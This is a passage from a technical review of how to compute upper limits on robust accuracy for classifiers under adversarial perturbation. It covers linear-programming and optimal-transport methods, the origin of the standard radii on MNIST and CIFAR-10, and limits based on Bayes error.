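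| Sample | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0 | B |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | A |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.90 | B |
| 5 | 0 | 0.70 | C |

Each sample is 0.45 from the next one in the list, and sample 5 is 0.45 from sample 1. All the other distances are at least 0.65. At this radius, two samples conflict if they are at most 0.5 apart. The conflicts therefore form a ring of five, and no three samples all conflict with one another.

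A deterministic classifier can get at most two of the five samples right, or 40%, because any three on the ring include two neighbours. That equals the majority share, since classes A and B each have two samples. A randomised classifier can reach 50% by setting every q_v to 1/2. It can do no better, because each q_v appears in two of the five constraints, so the q_v sum to at most 2.5. The formula 1 − M/n gives 60%, since a matching contains at most two pairs.

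With three or more classes, the majority-optimal range can depend on whether the tester allows randomised classifiers. At ε = 0.25, no deterministic classifier beats the constant answer on these samples, but a randomised one beats it by ten points. Common benchmark models are deterministic, so anyone who uses the linear program should state that its ceiling also covers randomised classifiers.

### Keeping only the small sets

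The full linear program quickly becomes too large. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, so there are up to 5,001¹⁰, or about 10³⁷, sets. Dai and colleagues therefore keep only the sets with at most m samples, for example pairs (m = 2) or pairs and triples (m = 3). Dropping constraints can only raise the computed ceiling, so the result is still a valid upper limit.

The shortcut corresponds to an easier task for the classifier, in which the attacker must give it both the altered input and a list of m classes that includes the correct one. With m = 2, the classifier only has to choose between two classes.

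With pairs only, setting every q_v to 1/2 satisfies all the constraints, so the computed ceiling can never fall below 50%, however large the radius. With ten equally common classes, always predicting the same class scores 10%, so a curve computed from pairs cannot show where the majority-optimal range begins. Triples lower this artificial floor to 1/3 and sets of four lower it to 1/4. Only sets of ten can bring it down to the majority share.

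This limitation affects the choice of radii. If the curve for ten balanced classes starts at 100%, the 25-50-75% rule requires ceilings of 77.5%, 55% and 32.5%. A pairs-only curve can reach the first two but not the third. Including triples still isn't quite enough, because their floor is 33.3%.

With equal weights, the pairs-only program turns back into a matching problem. Make a left copy and a right copy of every sample. For each conflict between x and z, join the left copy of x to the right copy of z, and the left copy of z to the right copy of x. This graph is two-sided however many classes there are. If its maximum matching has M₂ edges, the pairs-only ceiling is

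$$1-\frac{M_2}{2n}.$$

A smallest vertex cover of the doubled graph, which has M₂ members by König's theorem, gives a solution that reaches this value. In that solution, q_v is 1, 1/2 or 0 according to whether the cover contains none, one or both of v's copies. Each conflict produces two edges with no copy in common, so the cover contains at least two of the four copies, and the two samples' q_v values add up to at most 1. No solution does better, because each matched edge limits a pair of copies to a total of 1. Three mutually conflicting samples give M₂ = 3 and a ceiling of 1/2, as before. A tester who already has a Hopcroft-Karp solver can therefore compute this limit without a linear-programming package. Dai and colleagues used general-purpose linear-programming solvers and suspected that a purpose-built algorithm would be faster.

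An even simpler shortcut solves each of the 45 two-class problems separately and combines the results. The attacker then has to pick the pair of classes before seeing the sample, which makes the accuracy ceiling much looser.

All these shortcuts give upper bounds on the ceiling, so a tester also needs a lower bound. Dai and colleagues get one from the Caro-Wei theorem. The samples are put in a random order, and each one is kept if it comes before all the samples it conflicts with. The kept samples contain no conflict, so some deterministic classifier gets all of them right. A sample with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1), and some classifier must have an accuracy at least as high as the average of these probabilities. On the ring of five, every sample has two conflicts, so the lower bound is 33%, a little below the true ceiling of 40%. Dai and colleagues tighten the bound by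 making samples with a high q_v in the pairs-only solution more likely to come early in the order.

### Ceilings on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Dai and colleagues use the L2 norm in all their experiments. They could solve the full program for three classes, and the table shows the resulting ceilings for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7.

| L2 radius | Whole training set | 1,000 training images per class | Test set |
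|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 99.6% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 2.5 | 97.4% | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| 3.0 | 89.0% | 91.2% | 92.3% |
| 3.5 | 74.1% | 77.2% | 78.2% |
| 4.0 | not given | 59.2% | 60.1% |

The 25-50-75% rule would work well here. With three balanced classes, its targets are ceilings of 83%, 67% and 50%. On the samples of 1,000 images per class, the ceiling falls to 83% at a radius between 3.0 and 3.5, to 67% between 3.5 and 4.0, and to 50% beyond 4.0.

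Pairs alone would have given the same answer over most of this range. On MNIST and on three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships), triples made a difference only once the lowest possible error exceeded about 40%. A second set of three classes from each dataset showed the same pattern.

With all ten classes and the full training sets, Dai and colleagues could no longer solve the full program and relied on the shortcuts. At small radii, the upper limits from pairs, triples and sets of four were almost identical. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, adding 3 million triples and 10 million sets of four did not change the limit. The lower limit from the Caro-Wei theorem was also close to these upper limits, so the true ceiling must be close to all of them. The lower and upper limits begin to diverge at a radius of about 3.0 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10.

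Triples have so little effect because a triple's constraint rules out the pairs-only solution only when all three samples have a q_v around 1/2, and at small radii hardly any sample does. If one sample has a q_v of 1 and the other two have 0, the constraint already holds.

The agreement at small radii is good evidence that pairs are enough there. It says little about larger radii, where the pairs-only limit can't fall below 50% and the Caro-Wei limit becomes loose. The computing time also rises steeply. For CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4, Dai and colleagues report these times:

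| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Pairs only | 3 minutes |
| Caro-Wei limit | 3 minutes |
| All 45 two-class problems, one after another | 5.5 minutes |
| Pairs and triples | 2.9 hours |
| Sets of up to four | unfinished after a day |

The 45 two-class problems also show how much the choice of classes matters. On MNIST at a radius of 3, the lowest possible error is much higher for 4 against 9 and for 7 against 9 than for any other pair. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4, the three hardest pairs are those among birds, deer and frogs, with birds against deer the hardest. Bhagoji and colleagues wrote that they chose classes 3 and 7 arbitrarily and that other choices gave similar results. That may hold for most pairs, but a tester who looked only at 3 against 7 would overestimate the ceiling for the whole digit dataset.

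### The gap between trained networks and the ceiling

On three-class CIFAR-10, adversarially trained networks fall far below the accuracy ceiling. Dai and colleagues trained them with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under attack. At a radius where the lowest possible error is close to zero, the networks' error was barely below 0.6, compared with 0.67 for guessing among three balanced classes.

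Dai and colleagues measured both the error and the ceiling on training images, so the gap can't come from testing the networks on new images. A weak attack can't explain it either, because they used a refined version of projected gradient descent, and a stronger attack would only widen the gap.

That leaves the networks and how they are trained. Dai and colleagues tried three sizes of network on the same three CIFAR-10 classes. The larger networks did better only at the smallest radius, 1, where a perfect score is possible. Dai and colleagues also removed the images that even the optimal classifier can't reliably get right, in case these were disrupting training. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, this raised the error over the full training set from 0.57 to 0.64.

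The gap is not specific to one training method. Dai and colleagues also looked up the best models with certified robustness, for which a proof replaces the attack:

| Dataset | L2 radius | Error of the best certified model |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

They give the lowest possible error as 0 in all four cases. On MNIST at a radius of 2.0, the 0 must be rounded, because their results for the digits 1, 4 and 7 show an error of at least 0.45% among those three classes. The correction is tiny compared with 0.44.

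These figures date from 2023 and don't cover later models, but they show that a high ceiling is weak evidence that a radius suits current training methods. In the two-class comparison on the diabetes table, the small size of the trees accounted for most of a similar gap. The image models have millions of parameters and still can't fit the training images robustly. A nearest-neighbour classifier would get a perfect score on those images wherever the ceiling is 100%, but there is no particular reason to expect it to do well on new photographs.

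### A faster approximation for larger radii

García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, start from the problem of choosing ε. Adversarial training at many radii takes a great deal of computation, so they propose computing the lowest possible error first. They solve the same problem as Dai and colleagues, in its transport form, and compare two algorithms.

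One is the linear program, restricted to small sets. The algorithm lists these sets by starting with single samples and building each larger set from two smaller ones that differ in one sample. It then checks whether all the regions in the merged set have a common point. The paper describes the L-infinity norm as the easy case, since the check only involves intersecting boxes.

The other algorithm is a version of Sinkhorn's method, which is widely used in optimal transport. It adds a small penalty that keeps the plan spread out over many moves, then solves the penalised problem by repeatedly rescaling the plan, one class at a time, until the weights match the data. The computed error is always lower than the linear program's, so the ceiling is slightly too high but still valid. A smaller penalty gives a more accurate answer but takes longer and eventually causes numerical problems. García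 Trillos and colleagues typically set its strength to about 0.01.

They also prove how much accuracy the restriction to small sets can cost. Suppose the attacker's best plan puts a total weight of λ_k on meeting points shared by exactly k classes. Keeping only sets of up to L samples then raises the computed ceiling by at most

$$\sum_{k>L}\left(\frac{k}{L}-1\right)\lambda_k .$$

With pairs only (L = 2), a weight of 0.02 on triples can raise the ceiling by at most one percentage point. A tester can't evaluate this formula without first solving the full problem, but it shows that leaving out large sets raises the ceiling only slightly if the best attack rarely uses them.

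The best attack can use fewer triples as the radius grows. Take six samples under the L2 norm. Three of them, all of different classes, form a triangle with sides of length 1, and each has a partner outside the triangle, 2.02 away. From ε = 0.577, the best attack moves the three inner samples to one point and leaves the outer ones alone, so the ceiling is 4/6. The pairs-only calculation can give each inner sample a q_v of 1/2, which makes the ceiling 4.5/6. This overstatement of 1/12 is exactly what the formula allows. Just above ε = 1.01, each inner sample can meet its partner, so the best attack uses three pairs and no triples. The ceiling falls to 3/6, and the pairs-only calculation is exact again.

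In their main experiments, García Trillos and colleagues used 100 images from each of the ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10, under both the L2 and the L-infinity norm. Pairs and triples gave nearly identical results as long as the lowest possible error stayed below 30%. In smaller tests with four classes of 50 images each, they could solve the full problem. Pairs alone usually gave the full answer up to an error of about 30%. Above that, the shortcuts began to understate the error, especially under the L-infinity norm. This fits the box result, because every mutually conflicting triple of boxes has a common point and adds a constraint.

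The two algorithms differ mainly in how well they scale to large radii. With sets of up to three samples, the worst-case estimate for 100 images per class is around 100⁹ steps for the linear program and 100³ for Sinkhorn's method. On real data at small radii, the number of steps is far below the worst case because few sets have a common point. The number of such sets rises sharply as the radius grows, and the linear program had to be stopped early while Sinkhorn's method kept running. Sinkhorn's results stayed close to the exact ones wherever the two could be compared.

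The experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest that the exact method is fast enough for small radii, since the pairs-only program took three minutes on 50,000 images. Sinkhorn's method is faster, which makes it more useful at larger radii, but it has the same blind spot because it works with the same restricted sets.

García Trillos and colleagues regard the larger radii as unimportant in practice. They consider a lowest possible error of 20% already extremely large and a reason to train with a smaller radius. For ten balanced classes, that would rule out nearly everything the 25-50-75% rule selects, because its smallest radius already forces an error of at least 22.5%. Vos and Verwer, however, wanted radii that make a comparison between algorithms demanding, while García Trillos and colleagues wanted a radius at which a trained model is still useful.

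## Image benchmarks whose usual radius leaves the ceiling near 100%

Most robustness tests on images use a customary radius that was chosen without computing a ceiling. Under the L-infinity norm, the usual radius is 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 radii lie in the no-effect range of the training images, so they are too small by Vos and Verwer's criterion. Yet trained models lose much of their accuracy at these radii, and some lose far more than others.

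### Where the radii came from

The earliest argument for a particular radius was based on pixel precision. An 8-bit image can't record a difference smaller than one grey level, so Goodfellow and colleagues reasoned that a classifier shouldn't react to one. This supports a radius of about 1/255. They justified their much larger radius for MNIST separately, on the grounds that each pixel roughly encodes ink or no ink.

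*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) instead derived the radius from the data, setting it to a tenth of the average L2 distance from a training sample to the nearest sample of the opposite class. Two samples of opposite classes then conflict only if they are at most a fifth of that average distance apart, so this rule tends to pick radii with little or no effect on the ceiling.

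*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tested radii from 2 to 128 grey levels on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, then used radii of 16 or less in its other experiments. Perturbations that small look like slight noise, if people notice them at all, but already cause many errors.

The usual radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 go back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, in which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained and tested networks at those values. They wanted the allowed region to contain only images that a person would see as similar, but they give no reason for either number in their main text. They objected to a much larger radius, 0.7, at which Shaham, Yamada and Negahban had reported 70% accuracy, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey. The same argument makes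 0.5 too large for any dataset scaled from 0 to 1.

Other values stayed in use for a while. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used 0.3 for MNIST but 4/255 for CIFAR-10. It also used 0.005, little more than one grey level, for Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) tested ImageNet models at both 4/255 and 16/255. It compared them with other groups' published networks at 16/255 but had to recreate the competing models at 4/255, so the smaller radius was probably not yet standard.

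*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image models, did much to standardize the usual radii. It set the radius at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. For the L2 norm, it used 0.5 on both CIFAR datasets. It took these values from earlier work, on the grounds that an image's true label should stay the same anywhere in its allowed region. That is a reason to avoid larger radii, but it doesn't explain why 8/255 makes a better test than 4/255 or 12/255.

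The same radii are standard in 2026. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models in RobustBench's rankings, which still used these radii for the L-infinity norm on all three datasets and the L2 norm on CIFAR-10. In November, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) followed a benchmark protocol that applies 8/255 to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced version of ImageNet. Medical images have no standard radius. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) used 4/255 and repeated the work at 8/255 because that radius is common for natural images. The overall trends were the same, though the robust models were slightly less accurate at 8/255.

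### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared the customary radii with the distances between images. For every training and test image, they used an exact search to find the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest train-train and test-train distances, in the L-infinity norm with pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The last column is half the train-train distance, which is the smallest radius at which two training images conflict.

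| Dataset | Radius they took as typical | Smallest train-train distance | Smallest test-train distance | First training conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the train-train distances as three to seven times the typical radius, which is right for the first three datasets, but on Restricted ImageNet the factor is 36. Two images conflict when the radius reaches half the distance between them, so the margin is half of each factor. On SVHN, a radius only one and a half times the usual one would create a conflict.

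The MNIST comparison uses a radius of 0.1, a third of the customary 0.3, so it looks more favourable than it should. But no training images conflict at 0.3 either, because the first conflict appears at 0.369. On CIFAR-10, the first conflict appears at 27 grey levels, far above the usual radius of 8.

Yang and colleagues removed a few images before measuring the distances for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. SVHN has one picture that appears twice, labelled once as "1" and once as "5", and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three pictures that each appear once as a cat and once as a dog, and two very noisy images. Including these images makes the class separation zero on both datasets but barely lowers the ceiling. Removing three of SVHN's 73,257 training images eliminates every conflict at the usual radius, so at most three errors are unavoidable and the ceiling is at least 99.99%.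 By the same reasoning, at most eight errors are unavoidable among Restricted ImageNet's 257,748 images.

CIFAR-100 comes much closer to a conflict. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) measured a smallest train-train distance of 0.067, or 17 grey levels, in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*. Two images that far apart conflict at a radius of 8.5 grey levels, so the usual radius of 8 has no effect on the ceiling, but by a margin of only half a level.

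None of these measurements covers the full ImageNet dataset. Restricted ImageNet groups dog breeds into one class, so photographs of two different breeds can't conflict there, but they can in ImageNet, where each breed is its own class. Splitting classes can reduce the separation but not increase it, so Restricted ImageNet's separation of 0.180 doesn't guarantee that a radius of 4/255 has no effect on ImageNet's ceiling.

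### Does separation show that robustness costs no accuracy?

Yang and colleagues argue that a classifier both accurate and robust must exist for data like these. Their classifier assigns each input to the nearest class. This extends the earlier nearest-neighbour argument from a finite sample to a whole population with any number of classes, provided the population's classes are more than twice the attacker's radius apart.

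Yang and colleagues were replying to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, which describes an artificial population where every highly accurate classifier has low robust accuracy. One feature usually matches the label, and many others are only weakly informative, with slightly different averages for the two classes. The result requires a radius large enough to swap those averages. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual radii are far too small to have a comparable effect on real images, and conclude that the loss of accuracy comes from current training methods.

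The measured distances support only part of this, because samples can be well separated even when their labels are meaningless. Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements with randomly assigned labels. On CIFAR-10, the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. The smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which is still above the 0.063 at which conflicts begin for a radius of 8/255. The ceiling for the training images is therefore 100% with random labels too, even though no classifier can predict random labels on new images better than by guessing.

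The distances show that conflicts between the sampled images don't limit models' robust accuracy. They don't show that anyone could learn a robust classifier from those images, and they can't rule out a trade-off in the wider population. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements don't imply perfect accuracy beyond the samples, though they expect nearly identical images from different classes to be rare.

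### Trained models at a radius with no effect on the ceiling

Training methods are noticeably less accurate with an attacker at 8/255 than without one, so this radius does affect learning. This table shows some of Yang and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 at 0.031, under a ten-step projected gradient descent attack. The robust training accuracy is the test score plus the gap they report between training and test.

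| Training method | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Local linearization | 91.4% | 26.6% | 22.1% |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.7% | 78.8% | 52.3% |

(Local linearization penalises a network when its loss curves sharply within the box. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.)

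The robust test scores range from 0% to 52% at a radius where no two training images conflict. But on the diabetes table, four tree-training methods tied at every radius that Vos and Verwer chose from the ceiling curve. A test of image models can therefore be informative even when the ceiling is at its top value, although the tabular results suggested otherwise.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model that Bunzel lists, a large network named MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28% at a radius of 8/255. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones failed. If the ceiling is close to 100%, the model falls about 25 percentage points short. Mistakes on unaltered images account for about 6 of those points, and the attacks cause the other 18 or so. The average robust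 accuracy of all 98 models at this radius is 53.4%.

Mądry and colleagues had reached 45.8% in 2017, against a weaker attack that, if anything, overstates their model's robustness. Robust accuracy has therefore risen by at least 29 points, while the ceiling has not changed.

### What causes the errors when the ceiling is 100%

Separating the radius's effect on the ceiling from its effect on trained models resolves the disagreement. Vos and Verwer's criterion concerns only the ceiling, and a radius can leave the ceiling unchanged while making it far harder to reach. When the ceiling is 100%, some classifier gets every sample right, so conflicts between samples explain none of a model's errors. Those errors must come from the training method, the training data or the type of model.

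On CIFAR-10, the largest drop in robust accuracy is between the training images and new ones. Adversarial training reaches 93.5% robust accuracy on the training images, 6.5 points below the ceiling, but 50 points less on the test set. By contrast, the networks that Dai and colleagues trained under the L2 norm already failed on the training images.

Yang and colleagues confirmed that the architecture did not cause the low accuracy under attack by training networks on the test images. One of their methods, robust self-training, minimises a weighted sum of the clean and worst-case losses. A wide residual network trained this way scored 41.8% under attack on the CIFAR-10 test set. The same architecture and method scored 99.99% when trained on the test images, although they also changed the optimiser and the length of training. Similar networks reached 99.98% on MNIST at a radius of 0.1 and 99.90%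 on SVHN.

Such a network is useless as a product, but it provides evidence that the distance measurements don't. A test set's ceiling depends on the distances between its images, and the two searches never compared one test image with another. A score of 99.99% under attack is strong evidence that the test set's ceiling is also near 100%, though not quite proof, since an attack can miss errors.

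A nearest-neighbour classifier can also reach the ceiling without learning much. Park and colleagues tested one on new images, using the L-infinity distance between pixels. Their table appears to list error rates under the heading "test accuracy", since the text calls the errors high and the figure for the easy MNIST digits is the lowest. If so, the classifier gets 79% of MNIST images right before any attack, but only 18% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on CIFAR-100. L-infinity distance counts only the largest difference at any pixel, so two photographs of horses can easily be farther apart than a photograph of a horse and one of a truck.

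A network does not need each class to form a tight cluster to be both accurate and robust. Park and colleagues propose that good accuracy requires such clusters, but MNIST fails their condition as badly as CIFAR-10 does, and the best MNIST network in the experiments by Yang and colleagues still has a clean accuracy of 99.6% and a robust accuracy of 98.7% at a radius of 0.1. Park and colleagues found that some images of the same class are as far apart as the scale allows in all five datasets they measured, and concluded that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the images. Tight clusters would be enough for a nearest-neighbour classifier, but a network can do without them by learning a better measure of similarity.

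Model size also matters. Mądry and colleagues trained a simple network on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, starting with very few units and repeatedly doubling its size. Small networks trained against projected gradient descent ended up predicting the same class for every image, although networks of that size can learn to classify the unaltered digits accurately. The ceiling for the training images is still 100% at 0.3, so a model's collapse to a constant answer doesn't prove that the radius is too large for the data.

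Sometimes the training method fails by chance. Adversarial training is slow because it searches for an attack in many steps, so faster versions take only one. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe how, within a few passes through the data, a network trained this way can become very good at resisting the one-step attack while its accuracy against a multi-step attack drops to nearly 0%. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, the basic fast method avoids this collapse on CIFAR-10 only about half the time. With an added safeguard, all four runs avoided it and averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Every run used the same data and radius, so the ceiling was the same too.

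The main cause of the shortfall can also change. On SVHN, adding dropout to TRADES cut the gap between robust training and test accuracy from 24 points to 6, but test accuracy rose only from 58% to 63%, while training accuracy fell from 82% to 69%. Most of the remaining shortfall was then on the training images.

### How large a radius networks could learn in 2020

If the ceiling stays near 100% well past the customary radii, larger radii could be tested too, but early attempts to train networks at them failed. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) retrained the MNIST network at radii from 0.1 to 1.0 and had no success above 0.3. It called this understandable because people can clearly see the distortion at such radii.

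Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020) showed in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* that the difficulty of training at large radii was partly due to where training started. On MNIST, the training loss did not fall at radii above about 0.35 when they started from random weights. It did fall at 0.4 when they started from a network already trained at 0.3 and trained it for five more passes through the data. They got a similar result by starting with a radius of zero and raising it by 0.01 after each pass. On CIFAR-10, they started from a network trained at 8/255.

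| Dataset and training radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at the customary radius | Robust accuracy at the largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 only | 98% | 91% | 15% (at 0.4) |
| MNIST, 0.3 then 0.4 | 98% | 94% | 90% (at 0.4) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 1% (at 32/255) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 then 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 10% (at 32/255) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 then 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 16% (at 32/255) |

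The method worked very well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, training at a radius of 32/255 lowered the loss but otherwise failed, given that always predicting the same class would score 10%.

The ceiling curve does not predict this difference. Both of the largest radii are just above the radius at which training images first conflict, which is 0.369 on MNIST and 27/255 on CIFAR-10. Very few images can be in conflict at either radius. A conflict requires a distance of at most 0.8 on MNIST and 0.25 on CIFAR-10, while the average distance from a training image to the nearest one of another class is 0.990 on MNIST and 0.479 on CIFAR-10.

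The ceiling was more useful for catching a false result. Shaeiri and colleagues also trained an MNIST network at a radius of 0.5, and it scored 80% under the attack used in training. No classifier can score above about 11% at that radius, which is the share of the most common class. They recognised that the score was impossible and tried stronger attacks. Smaller steps reduced it to 30%, and a different use of the gradient reduced it to between 14% and 20%. This was still above the ceiling, so even the strongest attack missed some errors. The score at 0.4 held up under the same attacks.

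The 25-50-75% rule would give much larger radii for CIFAR-10 than anyone uses, because hardly any images conflict even at 32/255. The 2020 networks' accuracy was already close to chance at 32/255, so comparing them at the rule's radii would have shown almost no differences.

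## What a ceiling computed from a sample leaves out

The ceiling of nearly 100% for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 32/255 applies only to the images in the dataset and to a classifier that already has their labels. It overstates the achievable accuracy because it doesn't account for new images, classes that overlap, perturbations that change what a picture shows, or the limits of training methods.

### More samples, lower ceiling

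New samples can create conflicts but never remove any. Suppose a tester splits a dataset of n samples into parts, where part i has nᵢ samples and a maximum matching of Mᵢ edges. The parts share no samples, so their matchings together form a matching of the whole dataset, and its maximum matching M has at least ΣMᵢ edges. Therefore

$$1-\frac{M}{n}\;\le\;1-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i M_i\;=\;\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\Bigl(1-\frac{M_i}{n_i}\Bigr).$$

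The ceiling of the whole dataset is at most the weighted average of the ceilings of its parts.

The ceiling of a whole dataset can be much lower than the ceiling computed from a sample of it. The ten-sample example at ε = 0.05 can be split into two halves, one with the A samples at 0, 0.30 and 0.80 and the B samples at 0.60 and 1.00, and the other with the remaining five samples. Neither half contains a conflict, so both have a ceiling of 100%. The whole dataset has a ceiling of 70% because each of its three conflicts is between samples in different halves.

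A ceiling computed from one split doesn't limit scores on another. A training set with a ceiling of 80% doesn't rule out a test score of 90%, since the test set may contain fewer conflicts. A perfect score on one split also may not carry over to another. A nearest-neighbour classifier built from the first half has thresholds at 0.45, 0.70 and 0.90, and it gets all five samples in that half right under attack. On the second half, it gets only the samples at 0.10 and 0.20 right.

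The same bias appears when the ceiling is computed from a sample instead of the whole population. The classifier with the highest robust accuracy on the population has that same accuracy, on average, over random samples. A sample's ceiling is at least as high as any classifier's robust accuracy on that sample, so on average it is at least as high as the population's ceiling, although an individual sample's ceiling can be lower. Consistent with this, the ceilings that Dai and colleagues computed for three MNIST digits are lower for the full training set than for 1,000 images per class.

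The error can be large when there are many features. For example, if a table has 20 independent features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and labels are assigned by coin toss, no classifier can score above 50% on the population. At ε = 0.1, two rows with different labels conflict only if they differ by at most 0.2 in every feature. The probability of this is 0.36 for one feature and 0.36²⁰, or about one in 750 million, for all 20. A sample of 300 rows has about 22,400 pairs with different labels, so the chance of any conflict is about one in 33,000. The computed ceiling is therefore almost certainly 100%, twice the true value. A tester would need about 55,000 rows to expect one conflict.

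The cylinder-bands table has 277 rows and 37 features, so a shortage of rows may also explain much of its no-effect range. However, correlations between real features make conflicts more likely there than in the coin-toss table.

A tester can check for this bias by computing the ceiling on random quarters and halves of the data. If it keeps falling as the sample grows, the population's ceiling is probably lower still. A ceiling that stays at 100% is weaker evidence about the population, because the coin-toss table's ceiling would also stay at 100%.

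### Classes that overlap

Some errors are unavoidable because identical inputs can have different true classes. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on a population with no attacker:

$$\text{Bayes error}=1-\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\max_k P(y=k\mid x)\Bigr].$$

The best classifier picks the most probable class at each input x and is wrong whenever the true class is a different one. Its error rate, called the Bayes error, is 12.4% for the two bell curves with a 76% majority class.

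A sample ceiling can completely miss the error caused by overlap between classes. Values drawn from a bell curve practically never repeat, so the ceiling at ε = 0 is 100% for a sample of any size. At a positive radius, a large enough sample of a single feature reveals the overlap, because values from different classes lie close enough to conflict. With thousands of features, no realistic sample is that dense, so overlap makes the sample ceiling too high.

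Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, try to include the overlap by estimating the population first:

1. They estimate how each class spreads over the input space. For Moons, an artificial dataset of two crescents, they know the exact formula. For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 they use kernel density estimation, which puts a small bump of probability at every sample and adds up the bumps.
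2. They smooth the result by moving every input to a random point in its box.
3. They compute the Bayes error of the smoothed population.
4. They also count as errors all smoothed inputs from which a further move of up to ε could reach a region where another class is more probable.

If the estimate in step 1 is right, the first three steps give a valid limit, because an attacker does at least as much damage as random noise in the same box. On Moons at ε = 0.15, smoothing raises the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%, so no classifier's robust accuracy can exceed 90.76%. Step 4 lowers the published ceilings further:

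| Dataset | Radius | Published ceiling | Certified accuracy of their trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 85.72% | 84.24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | about 75% | 73.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 60.12% |

Zhang and Sun note that the best certified result on CIFAR-10 rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, and suggest that Bayes error explains the slow progress.

The CIFAR-10 ceiling of 67.49% at 2/255 is almost certainly too low. The most robust model in Bunzel's list scores 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255, and it would do at least as well at the smaller radius. AutoAttack can miss errors, but it would have to miss them on nearly 8% of the test images for the model's true accuracy to be as low as 67.49%. Zhang and Sun derive their ceiling for every possible classifier but compare it only with certified models.

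One likely cause is the density estimate. With very narrow bumps, the estimated population is practically the training sample, whose exact ceiling at 2/255 is 100%. Wider bumps make the classes overlap more and lower the ceiling. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training images per class, very few for estimating a density in 3,072 dimensions.

The formula can also give too low a ceiling when the distribution is known exactly, because step 4 perturbs inputs that step 2 has already moved. Suppose every input in class A is at 0, every input in class B is at 1, and ε = 0.4. A threshold at 0.5 is perfectly robust, since perturbation can move A's inputs no higher than 0.4 and B's no lower than 0.6. The smoothing in step 2 spreads A evenly from −0.4 to 0.4 and B from 0.6 to 1.4. Step 4 then counts the quarter of A above 0.2 as errors, because a further move of 0.4 takes it into B's region. A quarter of B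 is counted as errors for the same reason, so the formula gives a ceiling of 75% instead of 100%.

For Moons, the smoothing limit and the trained network together place the true ceiling between roughly 84% and 91%. For CIFAR-10, we can't determine the effect of overlap from these figures, but some overlap is real. Zhang and Sun point out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 images disagreed about more than a third of them. They give the example of a photograph that looks like a cat but could show a dog from behind.

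Bayes-error ceilings also depend on how strictly one defines robustness. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, accept an input as robust if at most a fraction κ of the points in its box get a different answer. They prove that under the optimal classifier such an input is fully robust in a smaller box, of radius

$$\varepsilon\,\bigl(1-(2\kappa)^{1/d}\bigr),$$

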